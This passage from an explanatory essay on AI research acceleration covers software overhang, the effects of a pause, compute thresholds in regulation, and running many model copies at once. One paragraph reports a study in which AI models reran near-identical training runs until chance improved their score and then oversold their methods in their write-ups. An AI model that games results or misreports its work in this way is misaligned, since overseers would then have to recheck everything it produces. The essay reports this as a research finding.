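Another explanation for Anthropic's acceleration is large-scale reinforcement learning, not automated research. The pseudonymous nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that began in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's showed a similar change only in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's speedup, because agents were still too weak, so Anthropic's may be the same effect of reinforcement learning arriving later. This is plausible, and it would mean that Anthropic's acceleration was a one-time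 change in rate and not the start of a feedback loop.

AI did poorly in the most direct test of whether it can find new methods by itself. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours on graphics processors to invent a way of improving a trained model. They compared the results with a human-invented method, published too recently to be in either model's training data, in which a model learns from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol's method produced 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after Owen and Bye accounted for how much it slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

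Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance gave them a better score, and both oversold their methods in their write-ups. People would therefore have to check every result, which would remove much of the benefit of automation. Newer models whose training data probably described the human method did better but still fell short of it, so implementing an idea was an obstacle as well as coming up with one. The test covers a single discovery, and Owen and Bye note that models a year older would have done far worse.

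AI does better when the goal is clear and a computer can check the result. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a program that adapts a trained model to new data. Those working with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The agent that shortened nanochat's training time had a similarly clear target. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that success on such tasks is weak evidence that AI can do research in which nobody knows in advance what a good answer looks like.

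If agents are mainly good at finding small, checkable improvements, they may use up the easy part of the overhang quickly and then slow down. This is the idea behind *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, which quotes Karpathy as saying that his agent's changes were real but not ground-breaking research. The changes included adjusting the constants in the rule for updating weights and even changing the starting point for the random numbers.

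Stockfish's history fits this pattern, since it improved unusually fast in its first year with Fishtest and more slowly afterward. But the chess and SAT studies don't give a value for *r*, because they measured how much software improved but not how much more effort people put into improving it. Nor did any of them involve a program that could work on its own successor, which is the source of the feedback in the model.

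### Would a pause end in a jump?

A common argument against pausing AI development is that chips would keep improving during the pause, so developers could train much larger models as soon as it ended, and several years of progress would happen in a short time. The size of that jump would depend on which activities the pause stopped.

If all AI research stopped for five years while hardware kept improving, processors would become 3.6 to 10 times faster at the rates in the two chess comparisons. That would be a noticeable jump, but at the current pace of software progress, a tenfold gain in efficiency takes only about 15 months. The stored computing power would be far larger if companies also kept buying chips. If their spending quadrupled every year, it would be about 1,000 times higher after five years, but investors seem unlikely to pay for that while nobody could use the chips to train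 better models.

If a ban covered only large training runs, researchers could keep looking for better methods on smaller ones. Five years of sixfold annual gains would multiply software efficiency by nearly 8,000. That is surely too high for research without large experiments, but even doubling every year would give a factor of 32, more than the gain from hardware alone. Much of this progress would show up in smaller models during the ban, but the extra benefit of combining new methods with larger runs could arrive suddenly when it ended. The SAT experiment may show something similar, since some successes appeared only when new solvers ran on the new machine.

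Jumps in progress after a pause are rare. Among several hundred graphs of progress, including AI Impacts' case studies and a large collection of technologies' costs and output, only the speed record for cars fits reasonably well. The record stood still from 1939 to 1947 because of the Second World War, and rose little until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft, and private buyers could get them after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds climbed very fast for two years. Even then, the record didn't quite return to its old trend, and another pause followed.

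Other pauses came from the technology itself. The capacity of optical cables stalled until engineers had made three changes that worked only together, and then caught up with its trend. Particle accelerators also improved in bursts, as each new design replaced one that had reached its limits. Both cases show that progress can speed up after a lull, but no government imposed either lull. US Prohibition was a government ban, and it ended in 1933. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that improvements built up during the ban had made alcohol much cheaper, though nobody has found good data on costs.

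American aircraft carriers are a possible counterexample. Naval treaties limited warship building between the wars, while aircraft kept improving. If a small escort carrier counts as 30% of a full-sized one, the US fleet grew from 7.3 carriers at the start of the war to 61.2 in 1945. But the country built them because it was at war, and would have built many even without the earlier treaties. The long gap in factoring records before September 2026 may be a better case, but the two records that ended it were only four to five years ahead of the old trend.

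Precedents are probably rare, because governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with permanent rules. Investors and skilled people also move to other fields during a ban and may be slow to return. A ban can slow hardware progress too. Record-breaking cars were a negligible part of the market for jet engines, so the engines kept improving, but AI companies are among the biggest buyers of AI chips. Still, deep learning researchers have many times beaten earlier results soon after getting faster hardware, so some catch-up after an AI pause is likely. Its size would depend on whether chipmakers had kept investing.

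AI companies' 2026 proposals are narrower than either kind of pause. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that companies adopt common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each one only after reaching a milestone in their ability to understand and monitor their models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, agrees that the field needs better measures and considers pretraining loss a good candidate for one.

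Kaplan thinks loss is useful for research but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, so companies could keep improving their models by doing more of it. A limit on loss could have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, which had a worse loss but scored 149 on Anthropic's index, compared with 137 for GPT-4.5.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among open reasoning models with equally good pretraining, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open frontier, with a range of 35 to 75%. If the same held for a cap on the leading companies, two years under the cap would produce about one year of normal progress. If the companies then returned to the trend they would have followed without the cap, lifting it could release at most about one more year of progress,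 or 1.3 years using the 35% estimate. Ivanov warns that the result may not transfer to closed models, especially if a cap pushed every company to concentrate on the methods it still allowed.

Shorter delays could build up even less overhang. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in November that the company would postpone its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. Six weeks of work can't produce a jump equal to many years of progress, unless rivals use the time to move far ahead.

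Software overhang causes a different problem for limits on computing power. California's and New York's AI laws use 10^26 FLOP in training as a threshold for their strictest rules, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below it. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP now will need 10^25 in about 15 months. Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25, which would offset about 15 months of efficiency gains at that rate. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) worries that international agreements based on monitoring large computing clusters will fail because efficiency gains could soon let smaller, unmonitored clusters train dangerous models. According to a reply in the thread, Anthropic's figure covers only most of its models, so the strongest may have exceeded the 10^26 threshold.

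The tests on old machines are directly relevant to a limit on training runs, because a 75 MHz Pentium is also a fixed limit on computation. The strength of the best chess program that could run on one rose by nearly 800 points over two decades. Limiting training runs would likewise slow progress without stopping it. But methods adapted to large runs, and useful only there, would help less under the limit, which favors the regulator. The tests can't show how developers would behave under a ban, because developers were always free to move to faster machines.

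### Could a new system run in a million copies?

Sandberg's original argument for a sharp transition depended on spare hardware. In a modern version, the spare hardware is the chips used to train a model. Training takes so much more computation than running the model that the same chips can afterward run a huge number of copies. If the model could do the work of a skilled researcher, its developer would gain the equivalent of an enormous research staff in a day.

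Take a hypothetical model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token and took 10^26 FLOP to train over 90 days. Writing a token takes two operations per parameter, or 2 × 10^11 FLOP, so the computation that trained the model could write

10^26 / (2 × 10^11) = 5 × 10^14 tokens.

Ninety days are about 7.8 million seconds, so the same chips could generate 64 million tokens per second. If each copy generates 50 tokens per second, ten times as fast as a person reads, the chips could run about 1.3 million copies at once. In practice, fetching weights from memory and keeping track of long documents would leave the chips partly idle. If they worked a tenth as efficiently as in training, they could still run about 130,000 copies.

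A large company has far more chips than one such run needs. At MIT FutureTech's price, Anthropic's spending in the third quarter of 2026 would buy about 95 runs of 10^26 FLOP. By the same arithmetic, that much computing power could run about 12 million copies of the hypothetical model, if the company used it for nothing else.

The last condition is the main weakness of the argument. In Sandberg's scenario, the chips have nothing comparable to do until the program arrives. In 2026, companies were already using them to run the new system's predecessors for paying customers, train other models and test ideas. A company whose spending on computing quadruples every year is unlikely to leave much of its computing capacity unused. The two factoring records show that some machines sit idle. But if RSA-896 took three times as much computation as the published estimate for RSA-260, factoring it cost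 about as much as Anthropic spends on computing in 15 minutes.

To run millions of copies of a new model, a developer would therefore have to take chips away from other work. It could do so quickly, and might want to if the copies were worth more as researchers than as a product. The gain would depend on how much better the new model was than the one it replaced, so a slightly better model would make the whole workforce only slightly better. The change would be sudden only if the new model crossed a threshold and could complete whole projects that its predecessor always failed, as when airplanes first had the range to cross the Atlantic. Copies doing research would also compete with their own experiments for chips. Under Greenblatt's formula, 100 times as much labor with the same research compute speeds up progress by a factor of about 13, but using half of that compute to run the copies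 would reduce the factor to about 9.

The studies of trained networks support the premise that running a network takes little compute compared with training it, most clearly in the estimates for KataGo on a 2001 PC. Jones's results with Hex suggest that developers can widen the gap by training more. Reasoning models have narrowed it, because their responses are so long that the same chips can complete far fewer tasks at once. None of these studies tested whether many copies of a program can solve a problem that one copy can't, which matters more for the speed of research than how many copies existing hardware could run.
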